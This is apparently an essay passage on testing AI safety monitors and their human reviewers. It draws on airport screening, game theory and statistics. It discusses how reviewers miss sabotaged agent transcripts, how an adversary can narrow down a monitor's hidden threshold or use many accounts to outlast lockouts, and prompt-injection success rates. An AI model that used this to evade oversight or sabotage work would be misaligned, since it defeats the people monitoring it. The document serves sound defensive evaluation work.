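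Threat image projection has a different weakness as a measure, because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images from their own machines. The screeners judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags.

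The average hit rate at that airport was 88%. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, and only because it looked wrong, their hit rate on the rest would be about 82%, so poor images alone could not account for most of the 88%. The ratings also came from screeners whom the researchers had trained to spot such faults and who had unlimited time to look.

An 88% hit rate can be reconciled with the leaked 96% miss rate from US checkpoints in 2015 because the two tests cover different things. A projected threat tests one person reading one image, and the test ends when that person presses a button. The test leaves out the body scanner, the metal detector and the colleague who searches the bag by hand. The projected threats also come from a library that screeners see repeatedly, so the hit rate is weak evidence of how often they would catch an item unlike any in the library.

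### People checking the work of AI

There is little direct evidence on people who review AI output. The most detailed recent experiment involved programmers checking a coding agent's work, which is similar to reviewing a monitor's alarms but not the same.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that did not make them fail. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

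Participants readily fixed the defects that the checks exposed, but only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Many seem to have treated a passed check as proof that the code worked, despite the warning. A reviewer could make the same mistake when a monitor gives an action a low score.

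The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, which suggests that skill helped, though the groups were small. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. After the researchers showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but practice could explain part of the increase. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people.

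The 39% could be too low as a guide to professional review, because participants had to repair a defect as well as notice it, and few of them were experts. It could also be too high. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, far more than a reviewer of real agent sessions would expect, and nobody had tried to disguise the defects, which imitated honest errors.

In the experiment closest to an audit of agent logs, 25 people carried out 104 reviews of AI research records. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that reviewers rated a sabotaged record as more suspicious than an honest one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rarity of sabotage can't explain this result, because the researchers had told reviewers to expect it in half the records. Some harmful work is probably hard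 to recognise even when the reviewer is alert.

Neither experiment varied how rare the bad cases were or followed reviewers through a working shift, so neither measured how rarity or fatigue affects AI review. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and some said they checked less after the AI had been right repeatedly. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, but the evidence is self-reported. The basis for limits on working time is uncertain even at airports. In 2015 TSA was limiting X-ray operators to 30 minutes at a stretch, and it was unclear where that figure had come from.

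### From X-ray images to agent logs

The change in criterion should carry over to reviewing agent logs, because it affects how people decide, not how they search. People who compare a face with an ID photo also miss mismatches when mismatches are rare, even though comparing two faces requires no search.

Rarity can sometimes have the opposite effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the usual finding with experiments in which people widen a category as examples of it become scarce. For instance, someone who rarely sees a blue dot may start to call purple dots blue. "Suspicious" is a vaguer category than "gun", so reviewers of agent logs might start flagging harmless oddities. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether reviewers learn of their mistakes, and reviewers of AI alarms often will not.

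Reviewers of logs probably stop early too, but in a different way. A log can run to thousands of lines, and a reviewer who expects to find nothing may read only the summary. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that reading for longer would have found more defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, so the amount of activity was a poor guide to how careful they were.

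Other parts of the explanation are specific to visual search. Log reviewers do not press one of two keys every few seconds, so accidental key presses should matter less. In visual search, familiar shapes draw the eye. This has no exact counterpart in text, although a reviewer who has seen 50 planted data thefts might well look for data theft first. A separate experiment is needed to test this.

An X-ray operator looks at every bag, but a reviewer of alarms sees only flagged cases, so the mix of cases also depends on the detector's threshold. In the invented example of 10,000 coding sessions, a threshold of 70 flags 80 of the 100 harmful sessions, and one alarm in five is real. A threshold of 50 flags 95, but only one alarm in eleven is real. Suppose that, because real alarms are rarer at 50, reviewers confirm only 70% of them, compared with 85% at 70. The whole system would then catch 68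 harmful sessions at a threshold of 70 and 66 or 67 at 50, where reviewers would also have more than twice as many alarms to check.

### Rarity, workload and blind review in a test

A test of a monitor together with its reviewers therefore has to keep threats about as rare in the queue as they normally are, which makes testing slow. Suppose reviewers handle 500 alarms a week and five are real. Planting five more each week doubles the number of threats they see, which is already a noticeable change, and 100 test items still take 20 weeks. The mammography researchers accepted a similar delay when they spread their 100 cases over nine months. Planting all 100 items in one afternoon would be faster, but the test would then measure reviewers who have learned to expect an attack.

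Reviewers should also have their usual workload, including the number of cases, time per case, shift length and other duties. An expert who spends an hour on a single log can show whether it contains enough evidence to reveal the attack, but not whether a reviewer with 60 logs to clear in an hour would notice it.

Reviewers can know that a test programme exists, as the radiologists did when they gave their consent, but they must not know which cases the testers planted. They may recognise a planted log, perhaps by an odd file name or a project with no history, just as radiologists may recognise a badly merged X-ray image. Testers can check for this afterwards by showing reviewers a mixture of planted and genuine cases and asking them to pick out the planted ones. If reviewers do clearly better than chance, the test probably overstated their detection rate.

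## Mathematical models of an adversary who learns the detector

Mathematical models can include an adversary who studies what reviewers catch and changes tactics in response, which the experiments on reviewers did not. Researchers can then calculate how much the adversary gains by learning. The answers depend heavily on what the adversary can see, so each model also bears on how much testers should know.

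### A profile that passengers can test

In the late 1990s the FAA introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS). This software scored airline passengers on their ticket purchases and picked out the highest scorers for extra screening, along with a few passengers chosen at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that a group of attackers could learn whom the system ignored, and that purely random selection would then catch more of them. They made these assumptions:

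- The airport can give 8% of passengers extra screening. Random selection uses all 8% at random. CAPS uses 6% on the highest scorers and 2% at random.
- Extra screening catches 75% of armed attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. Chakrabarti and Strauss picked both figures arbitrarily.
- Passengers can tell when they get extra screening, and their scores stay fairly stable from trip to trip.
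- The group can send members on harmless trips without risk, and the profile fails to flag at least one of them.

Under random selection, the airport catches an attacker with probability

0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.29

Let *C* be the chance that the profile flags the attacker. Under CAPS, the probability is

0.02 × 0.75 + *C* × 0.75 + (0.98 − *C*) × 0.25 = 0.26 + 0.5 × *C*

The two systems are equally good when *C* is 6%. If the group sends someone it knows the profile ignores, *C* is zero and CAPS catches 26%, compared with 29% for random selection. (Chakrabarti and Strauss call this a gap of four percentage points, but their own figures make it three.)

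A more accurate profile doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a group has ten members, and the profile always flags eight of them and never flags the other two. If the group picks its attacker at random, *C* is 80% and the airport catches the attacker 66% of the time. If it first sends everyone on a harmless trip to see who gets flagged, it can pick one of the two who don't, and the rate falls to 26%.

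Real scores would be noisier than this, because CAPS compared passengers with others on the same flight. One trip without extra screening is therefore weak evidence that a passenger will escape it next time. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of trial trips, and repeated this for profiles of different accuracy. CAPS did worse than random selection once the group required four trips without a flag before it attacked, and the profile was useless once the group required six. The accuracy of the profile made little difference to either number.

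Their conclusion that profiling is less secure than random selection is still too strong. Suppose the profile flags half of the attackers who haven't tested it. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, call this figure a plausible first guess. CAPS would then catch 51% of those attackers, compared with 29% under random selection. It would catch more attackers overall unless over 88% of them had learned to avoid the profile. An operator might still prefer random selection if the few who had learned to avoid it could do most of the damage.

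Both papers found more to gain from improving the screening everyone receives. If ordinary screening caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, random selection would catch about 43%, and CAPS would catch 41% even of attackers who knew the profile did not flag them. Martonosi and Barnett also point out that a profile achieves nothing if the extra screening is no better than the ordinary kind.

### When a trial run puts the attacker off

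Martonosi and Barnett's main reply to Chakrabarti and Strauss is that a trial trip may show an attacker that the profile flags him. They consider a lone attacker who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Ordinary screening catches 20% of attackers, and extra screening catches 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this attacker for extra screening, and nobody is selected for it at random.

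Without a trial trip, the chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41%, so the attacker goes ahead. With a trial trip, there is a 60% chance that the attacker gets extra screening at the airport, realises that the real attempt would have only a 15% chance, and gives up. Otherwise the attacker goes ahead with an 80% chance. Probing therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32% (0.4 × 80%).

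This assumes the attacker is alone. If the attacker works with a second person who has the same 60% chance of being flagged, independent of the first, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is not flagged. The chance of a successful attack is then 51%, higher than without probing. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the chances would be independent, because intelligence services may know that the members of a group are connected. They also say that other numbers would produce the same reversal for a group.

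A similar question for an AI monitor is whether anything an attacker learns in one session can be used in another. An agent that forgets everything when its session ends is more like the lone attacker, while a person with 50 accounts is more like the group.

Deterrence can also increase the effect of a small improvement in screening. In another of Martonosi and Barnett's examples, each attacker requires a minimum chance of success before trying, and these minimums are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. Raising the share of attackers caught from 35% to 40% cuts the overall chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because some attackers no longer try. Nobody knows the real minimums, and an attacker who gives up on airports may choose another target.

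The profiling model implies that testers need to see what the adversary would see more than they need to know the detector's rules. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, attackers notice only who gets extra screening and never learn the profile itself. A red team testing a monitor should therefore see every block or delay that a real user or agent would see, over several attempts, and should report how many accounts and attempts it used. Testers shouldn't see flags that go silently to a reviewer, since these give an adversary less to learn from than visible blocks do.

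### Committing to a random schedule

An adversary can easily learn a profile because it treats the same person in much the same way each time. Random selection avoids this, but giving every target equal odds wastes effort on targets that matter little. A Stackelberg security game is a way to calculate better odds.

*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) defines a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender moves first by committing to a probability of covering each target. The attacker observes those probabilities, but not where the patrols will be on a given day, and then chooses one target. Each player has two payoffs for each target, one if it is covered and one if it is not. A player's expected payoff is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of coverage.

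The usual solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected payoff, and the defender chooses the probabilities that give the defender the best expected outcome given that response. If two targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the attacker chooses the one that is better for the defender. The defender can usually bring about this choice by shifting the probabilities very slightly.

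Suppose one patrol has to protect two targets. The payoffs for target A are a sample from Jain and colleagues, and those for B are invented:

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −20 | −10 | 30 |
| B | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |

Let *c* be the probability that the patrol is at A, so that it is at B with probability 1 − *c*. The attacker expects 30 − 40*c* from attacking A and −5 + 10*c* from attacking B. These are equal when *c* is 0.7.

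When *c* is below 0.7, the attacker prefers A and the defender's expected payoff is −20 + 25*c*, which rises with *c*. When *c* is above 0.7, the attacker prefers B and the defender's expected payoff is 5 − 10*c*, which falls as *c* rises. The defender's best choice is therefore *c* = 0.7, with an expected payoff of −2 if the attacker chooses B. At *c* = 0.71, the attacker strictly prefers B, and the defender's expected payoff is only 0.1 lower.

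Other schedules do worse against an attacker who knows them:

| Schedule | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A every day | B | −5 |
| B every day | A | −20 |
| Fixed rota, with A on 7 days in 10 | A, on a day when the patrol is at B | −20 |
| A or B with equal odds each day | A | −7.5 |
| A with a 70% chance each day | B | −2 |

The fixed rota and the 70% schedule put the patrol at A equally often, so the whole difference between −20 and −2 comes from whether the attacker can predict which days it will be there.

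### The schedule at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this approach in August 2007, according to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009). They used a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and later to choose which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. Security experts supplied the payoffs, based on the damage an attack could do, the chance of catching the attacker in traffic and the type of attacker. The program could be set, for instance, to a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur.

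The police had previously rotated their checkpoints with some random changes, but never used the same one two days running, so an observer who saw a checkpoint on one road knew that the road would be clear the next day. In Jain and colleagues' simulations, an attacker using simple pattern recognition could exploit both a plain rotation and a random schedule with this no-repeat rule, and ARMOR's schedule did better than either.

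In simulations of the dog patrols, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six dogs assigned with equal odds gave −1.47. The comparison favours ARMOR because the simulation uses the same payoffs and the same perfectly rational attacker that the program assumes when it calculates the best schedule. The result shows how much ARMOR would help if these assumptions were right, but it can't test them.

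*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which paid volunteers tried to steal treasure from pirates who guarded it on different schedules. The volunteers' knowledge of the schedule ranged from none to complete. ARMOR's schedule did better than an equal-odds schedule in every condition. Schedules that exploited people's mistakes did even better against some players.

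The evidence from the airport is weaker. Police at checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But according to Taylor and colleagues, the police had previously staffed only one checkpoint a day, and a larger budget now paid for several. More checkpoints would find more drugs on almost any schedule. Senior officers praised the system, which shows that it was workable and they trusted it.

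Nobody ran a controlled trial of ARMOR. Jain and colleagues explain that switching between the old and new schedules would not work, because attackers respond to what they have observed over a long period. *Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security* (Tambe, 2012) lists uncooperative adversaries among the main difficulties. Taylor and colleagues considered a red team, but thought it costly and dangerous for the staff involved. ARMOR's published record therefore contains no measured evasion rate.

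The game implies that testers should know the whole policy, including every probability, but not the day's draw. The defender's calculation assumes the attacker knows this much, so a red team with the same knowledge shouldn't do better than the model predicts. If it does, the model's payoffs may be wrong, or the draw may be less random than the defender thinks.

### What plays the part of the key

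Cryptographers reached a similar rule long before. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version, which is that security should depend only on the choice of key and designers should treat everything else as public. The key is a short secret, such as a password, that sender and receiver share. Kerckhoffs also required that they be able to change it whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, say people often forget this condition. The principle warns against relying on the design staying secret, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the design.

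The closest thing a monitor has to a cryptographic key is the random draw that decides which sessions get a full review. Each draw is easy to replace, and knowing it doesn't help an attacker predict the next one. The weakness of random review is that it covers few sessions. If reviewers read 2% of sessions and recognise 70% of the attacks they read, they have a 1.4% chance of catching any one harmful session and a 51% chance of catching at least one of 50. Random sampling therefore works much better against harm that takes many sessions than against a single disastrous act.

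Keeping a monitor's threshold secret gives little protection, because anyone who can estimate an action's score and see whether the monitor blocks it can quickly narrow the threshold down. On a scale from 0 to 100, seven well-chosen observations could be enough. The operator also can't change the threshold freely, because it has to suit the number of cases that reviewers can read.

Changing the threshold at random makes it harder to exploit, but can also catch fewer harmful sessions and raise more false alarms. In the invented example of 10,000 coding sessions, switching at random between thresholds of 50 and 90 catches 75 harmful sessions on average, with about 545 false alarms. A fixed threshold of 70 catches 80, with 297 false alarms. However, random switching catches an adversary who has learned to score just under 70 half the time. An operator would want evidence that such adversaries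 exist before accepting more false alarms and missed sessions.

A secret second detector could catch much more than random sampling, but it is hard to replace once an adversary learns about it. Its value also depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the main monitor. Suppose informed attackers get 45% of harmful sessions past the main monitor. If the second detector catches 60% of those, the evasion rate falls to 18%. If it catches only 10% because the developer trained both on the same examples, the rate is still about 40%. The second detector also has to work silently, because blocking sessions that the main monitor lets through would reveal it to attackers.

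None of these protects a monitor as well as a key protects a cipher. A good key protects every message, but a 2% sample leaves the other 98% of sessions to the ordinary monitor, where the adversary can exploit any weaknesses it has found.

### Objections to assuming a well-informed adversary

Real attackers may know less than these models assume, or choose badly. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) describes one such attacker, who has a limited view and sticks with the most attractive target found so far. In the two-target example, an attacker who always chose A would leave the defender with −2.5 on the 70% schedule. A defender who knew this habit could guard A every day and get 5, so preparing for a clever attacker lowers the defender's payoff when the attacker isn't clever.

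But wrongly assuming that the attacker can observe the schedule is usually safe. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in a class of games that includes ARMOR's, the defender's best schedule against an attacker who observes it is also an equilibrium schedule against one who can't, so the police don't have to know which kind of attacker they face. The result requires that a patrol able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, which may not hold where patrols follow fixed routes.

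The objection that payoffs are guesses is more serious. Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four and found that ARMOR's schedule hardly changed. This is limited reassurance because they did not vary the attacker's payoffs in this test, and the police know least about those. In the two-target example, the best schedule depends on the attacker's payoffs because it makes A and B equally attractive to the attacker.

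Errors in both sets of payoffs can combine to hurt the defender. Suppose an unguarded A is worth 40 to the attacker, not 30, and the defender loses 60, not 20, if an attack there succeeds. On the 70% schedule, the attacker now chooses A, and the defender's expected payoff is −14.5. With the right payoffs, the defender would cover A 75% of the time and expect −2.5. For AI monitors, the attacker's payoffs may be even harder to guess, because developers may not know what a misaligned model is trying to achieve.

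Secrecy also has some value even when it can't last, because it forces an adversary to make trial runs, each of which could expose it. If each trial carries an independent 5% chance of exposure, four trials carry a 19% chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that trials carried no risk. That assumption fits an airline passenger who does nothing harmful on a trial flight better than it fits an AI agent, because the operator can log every command the agent runs.

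A developer can measure the value of secrecy by comparing informed and uninformed red teams of similar skill. In the invented example of four adversaries, that value was 25 percentage points, which a leak could remove at once. The informed team should know everything except the current key. After the exercise, the developer should replace any secrets the testers learned. If replacing them takes months, the monitor is relying on the wrong kind of secret.

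## What a given number of tests can show

Comparing an informed red team with an uninformed one gives two evasion rates, and luck affects both. A team that got 3 of 10 items through might have got 1 or 5 through on another day. Statistical methods can estimate how much of a result could be luck if the tests are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't affect another. Checkpoint tests can be fairly close to independent, but attacks on AI systems often aren't, because red teams learn from earlier attempts.

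### When nothing gets through

A monitor that catches every item in *n* tests has an observed evasion rate of zero, but its true rate, *p*, may be higher. If the tests are independent, the chance of catching all *n* items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any rate above the bound would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so testers rule it out "with 95% confidence". The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

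| Clean tests | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% |

Claiming an evasion rate below 1% therefore takes 299 clean tests, and claiming one below 0.1% takes 2,995.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series, or 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

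One evasion in 299 tests raises the upper bound on the evasion rate to about 1.6%, and a team that allows for one evasion needs 473 tests to claim a rate below 1%. The team has to choose between these plans in advance. If it stops at 299 when the run is clean but continues to 473 after a single evasion, a monitor with a true evasion rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

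Comparing upper bounds can mislead a buyer because they are not best estimates. Suppose monitor A caught all 30 test items, while monitor B missed 50 of 1,000. The upper bound is 9.5% for A and about 6% for B, so a buyer comparing them would choose B. But a buyer who initially considered every evasion rate equally likely would now put the chance that A's true rate is below 5%, the rate observed for B, at about 80%.

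*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends combining the test result with everything known beforehand and keeping the full range of uncertainty. A buyer who knew how often checkpoints fail might start out less confident in A and end up well below 80%.

### Intervals for real counts

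When some items get through and others don't, the exact method gives both a lower and an upper limit for the detection rate. Guards at federal buildings found the item in 14 of GAO's 27 tests. The lower limit is the detection rate at which they would find 14 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which they would find 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The same method works for the leaked airport count from 2015, in which screeners stopped 3 of 70 items.

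| Tests | Items detected | 95% range for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal buildings, GAO | 14 of 27 | 32% to 71% |
| Airports, leaked count | 3 of 70 | 1% to 12% |
| Veterans' hospitals, GAO | 0 of 30 | 0% to 9.5% (upper bound only) |

Many textbooks teach a simpler method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, concluded that the usual textbook advice on when this method is safe "cannot be trusted". For the airport count, the method gives a range that starts below zero. For the hospitals, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 30 visits leave no uncertainty.

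Even the exact ranges are only illustrative here, because they account for chance in the test results but not for how the sites were chosen. Of the 14 federal buildings that GAO tested, 11 were high-risk. If guards search more carefully at such buildings, the detection rate across the roughly 2,500 buildings with contract guards could be below 32%. Testing more buildings chosen in the same way would narrow the range but would not correct this bias.

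The hospital count also combines very different sites. At one of the two hospitals with metal detectors, GAO investigators found the detector not in use. At the other, the detector sounded an alarm, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator. For hospitals with a detector in use, the result is therefore 0 of 1, and the upper bound on the detection rate is 95%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy across the population need wider uncertainty intervals, because chance also affects which questions end up in the test. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the test questions without a clear difference across the population.

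A red team that has written 40 attack scenarios can report a fairly precise evasion rate for those 40. Operators usually care more about attacks that nobody has written yet, and the confidence interval for those is wider. Even that interval is valid only if the 40 scenarios resemble a random sample of what adversaries will try, and adversaries don't choose their attacks at random.

### How a small rate grows over repeated attempts

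If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of evading detection, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in 100. An evasion rate just under 1% may therefore be too high if the adversary can try 100 times. Showing with 95% confidence that an adversary with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once would take 5,841 tests with no evasions.

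The formula assumes that failure costs the adversary nothing. Let *c* be the chance that an attempt fails and the operator notices and shuts the adversary out for good. The chance of success within *k* attempts is then

*p* ÷ (*p* + *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *c*)^*k*)

With *p* at 1% and up to 100 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt leads to shutdown | Chance of at least one success |
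|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 99% (every failure) | 1% |

Even imperfect detection of failed attempts helps a lot. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the adversary shut out, the adversary makes about nine attempts on average before succeeding or being shut out, so allowing more than 100 attempts would make almost no difference.

The shutdown has to apply to the adversary, not just to one session. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a person with 50 accounts who loses one after each failure still has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. Some operators also tolerate several failures before a human steps in. Anthropic's auto mode has a limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. At the same 1% rate, an adversary has about a 3% chance of succeeding before reaching the first limit and about an 18% chance before reaching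 the second.

Measured success rates usually rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the first formula predicts. The available figures come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. These tests measure agents rather than monitors, but the arithmetic is the same.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, describes five attack tasks, each tried 25 times against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic published figures for two newer models in its July 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.

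| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The gap probably exists because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt and about 50% for 100. The formula would give 99% for 100 attempts because it treats every scenario as average. An adversary who knew which half was weak would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

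### Where the tests are not independent

Tests at the same site tend to have similar results, because they share guards, equipment and habits. With *m* tests per site and a correlation *ρ* between the results of any two tests at the same site, *n* tests are worth only about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. GAO's 27 tests at 14 buildings averaged just under two per building. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth about 18 independent tests.

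The loss can be much larger in AI testing, where scenarios are easy to repeat. A red team that runs 40 scenarios 200 times each has 8,000 results. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.05, those results provide as much information as about 730 independent tests. If it is 0.5, they provide as much as about 80. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for such calculations, standard errors that account for repeated runs of the same item can be more than three times those that evaluators usually report. Offsetting a threefold increase would take nine times as many independent tests.

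Copies of one model tend to miss the same attacks. If three reviewers each miss 1% of attacks independently, all three will miss about one attack in a million. If the reviewers are copies of one model reading the same material, all three could miss close to 1%.

Different models may also share weaknesses. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition to attack 13 models. They found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Competitors could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate the overlap.

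The formulas are least reliable when the adversary searches adaptively. Each attempt can draw on what the adversary learned from earlier ones, so the chance of success may rise from almost nothing to near certainty within one search. An adaptive team that fails 299 times in a row has completed one unsuccessful search, not 299 independent tests, and its 300th attempt may be the first to use what it has learned.

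One way to keep the mathematics valid is to count each attacker's whole search as a single test. If 30 separate teams of similar skill each attack a monitor for a week and none gets through, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such team would succeed in a week is 9.5%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 teams. Few developers could afford that many, so tight statistical bounds on adaptive attacks will be rare.

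Running static tests thousands more times gives a more precise estimate of how often existing attacks succeed, but it doesn't show how often attacks developed for the system would succeed. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time.

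The rule for stopping a search also affects the estimated success rate. Suppose a team stops at its first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the reported rate will average about 4.7%, because lucky early successes produce very high figures. The team should report how it decided to stop, or estimate the rate with new attempts after the search ends.

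### The average and the worst scenario

A team with 300 tests has to choose between testing a few kinds of attack thoroughly and testing many kinds briefly. If all 300 come back clean, the bound on the average evasion rate is the same either way, but the bound on the worst kind is not:

| Kinds of attack | Tests of each | Upper bound on the average | Upper bound on the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
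| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 30 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% | 63% |

The average gives each kind equal weight. Averaging the ten bounds in the second row would give 9.5%, which is far too pessimistic as a bound on the average. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several cautious bounds compounds their pessimism. But 9.5% is the right bound for the worst kind, which an adversary will use if they can find it.

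The average success rate can be much lower than the rate in the most vulnerable scenario, as it was in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of these were in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who chose that scenario would have a 54% chance of at least one success in ten tries, compared with 5% when calculated from the average rate.

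The average success rate and the number of scenarios broken can even move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's coding tests, adding a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but increased the number of scenarios with at least one success from 8 to 11 out of 40. The changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a reader who saw only one measure would not know that the other had moved the opposite way.

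Which scenario is worst also depends on the damage an attack would do. The five tasks behind CAISI's 57% average ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high rate on the email task.

### Reporting the search effort

A worst-case result needs a description of how hard the team searched for failures. If 1% of attacks on a scenario succeed, the chance of seeing at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts and 87% in 200. In Anthropic's browser tests, with auto mode on, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. But each scenario got only ten attempts, so even if the attempts were independent, one scenario could have a success rate as high as 26% per attempt. The browser result is not comparable with the coding tests, in which the same model, without extra safeguards,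 failed at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios with 200 attempts per scenario.

Testing many scenarios can also make the worst one seem worse than it is. If 100 scenarios all have a true evasion rate of 5% and a team tries each 20 times, there is an 80% chance that at least one will show an evasion rate of 20% or more. The team can correct for this by retesting the scenario that looked worst and reporting only the new rate.

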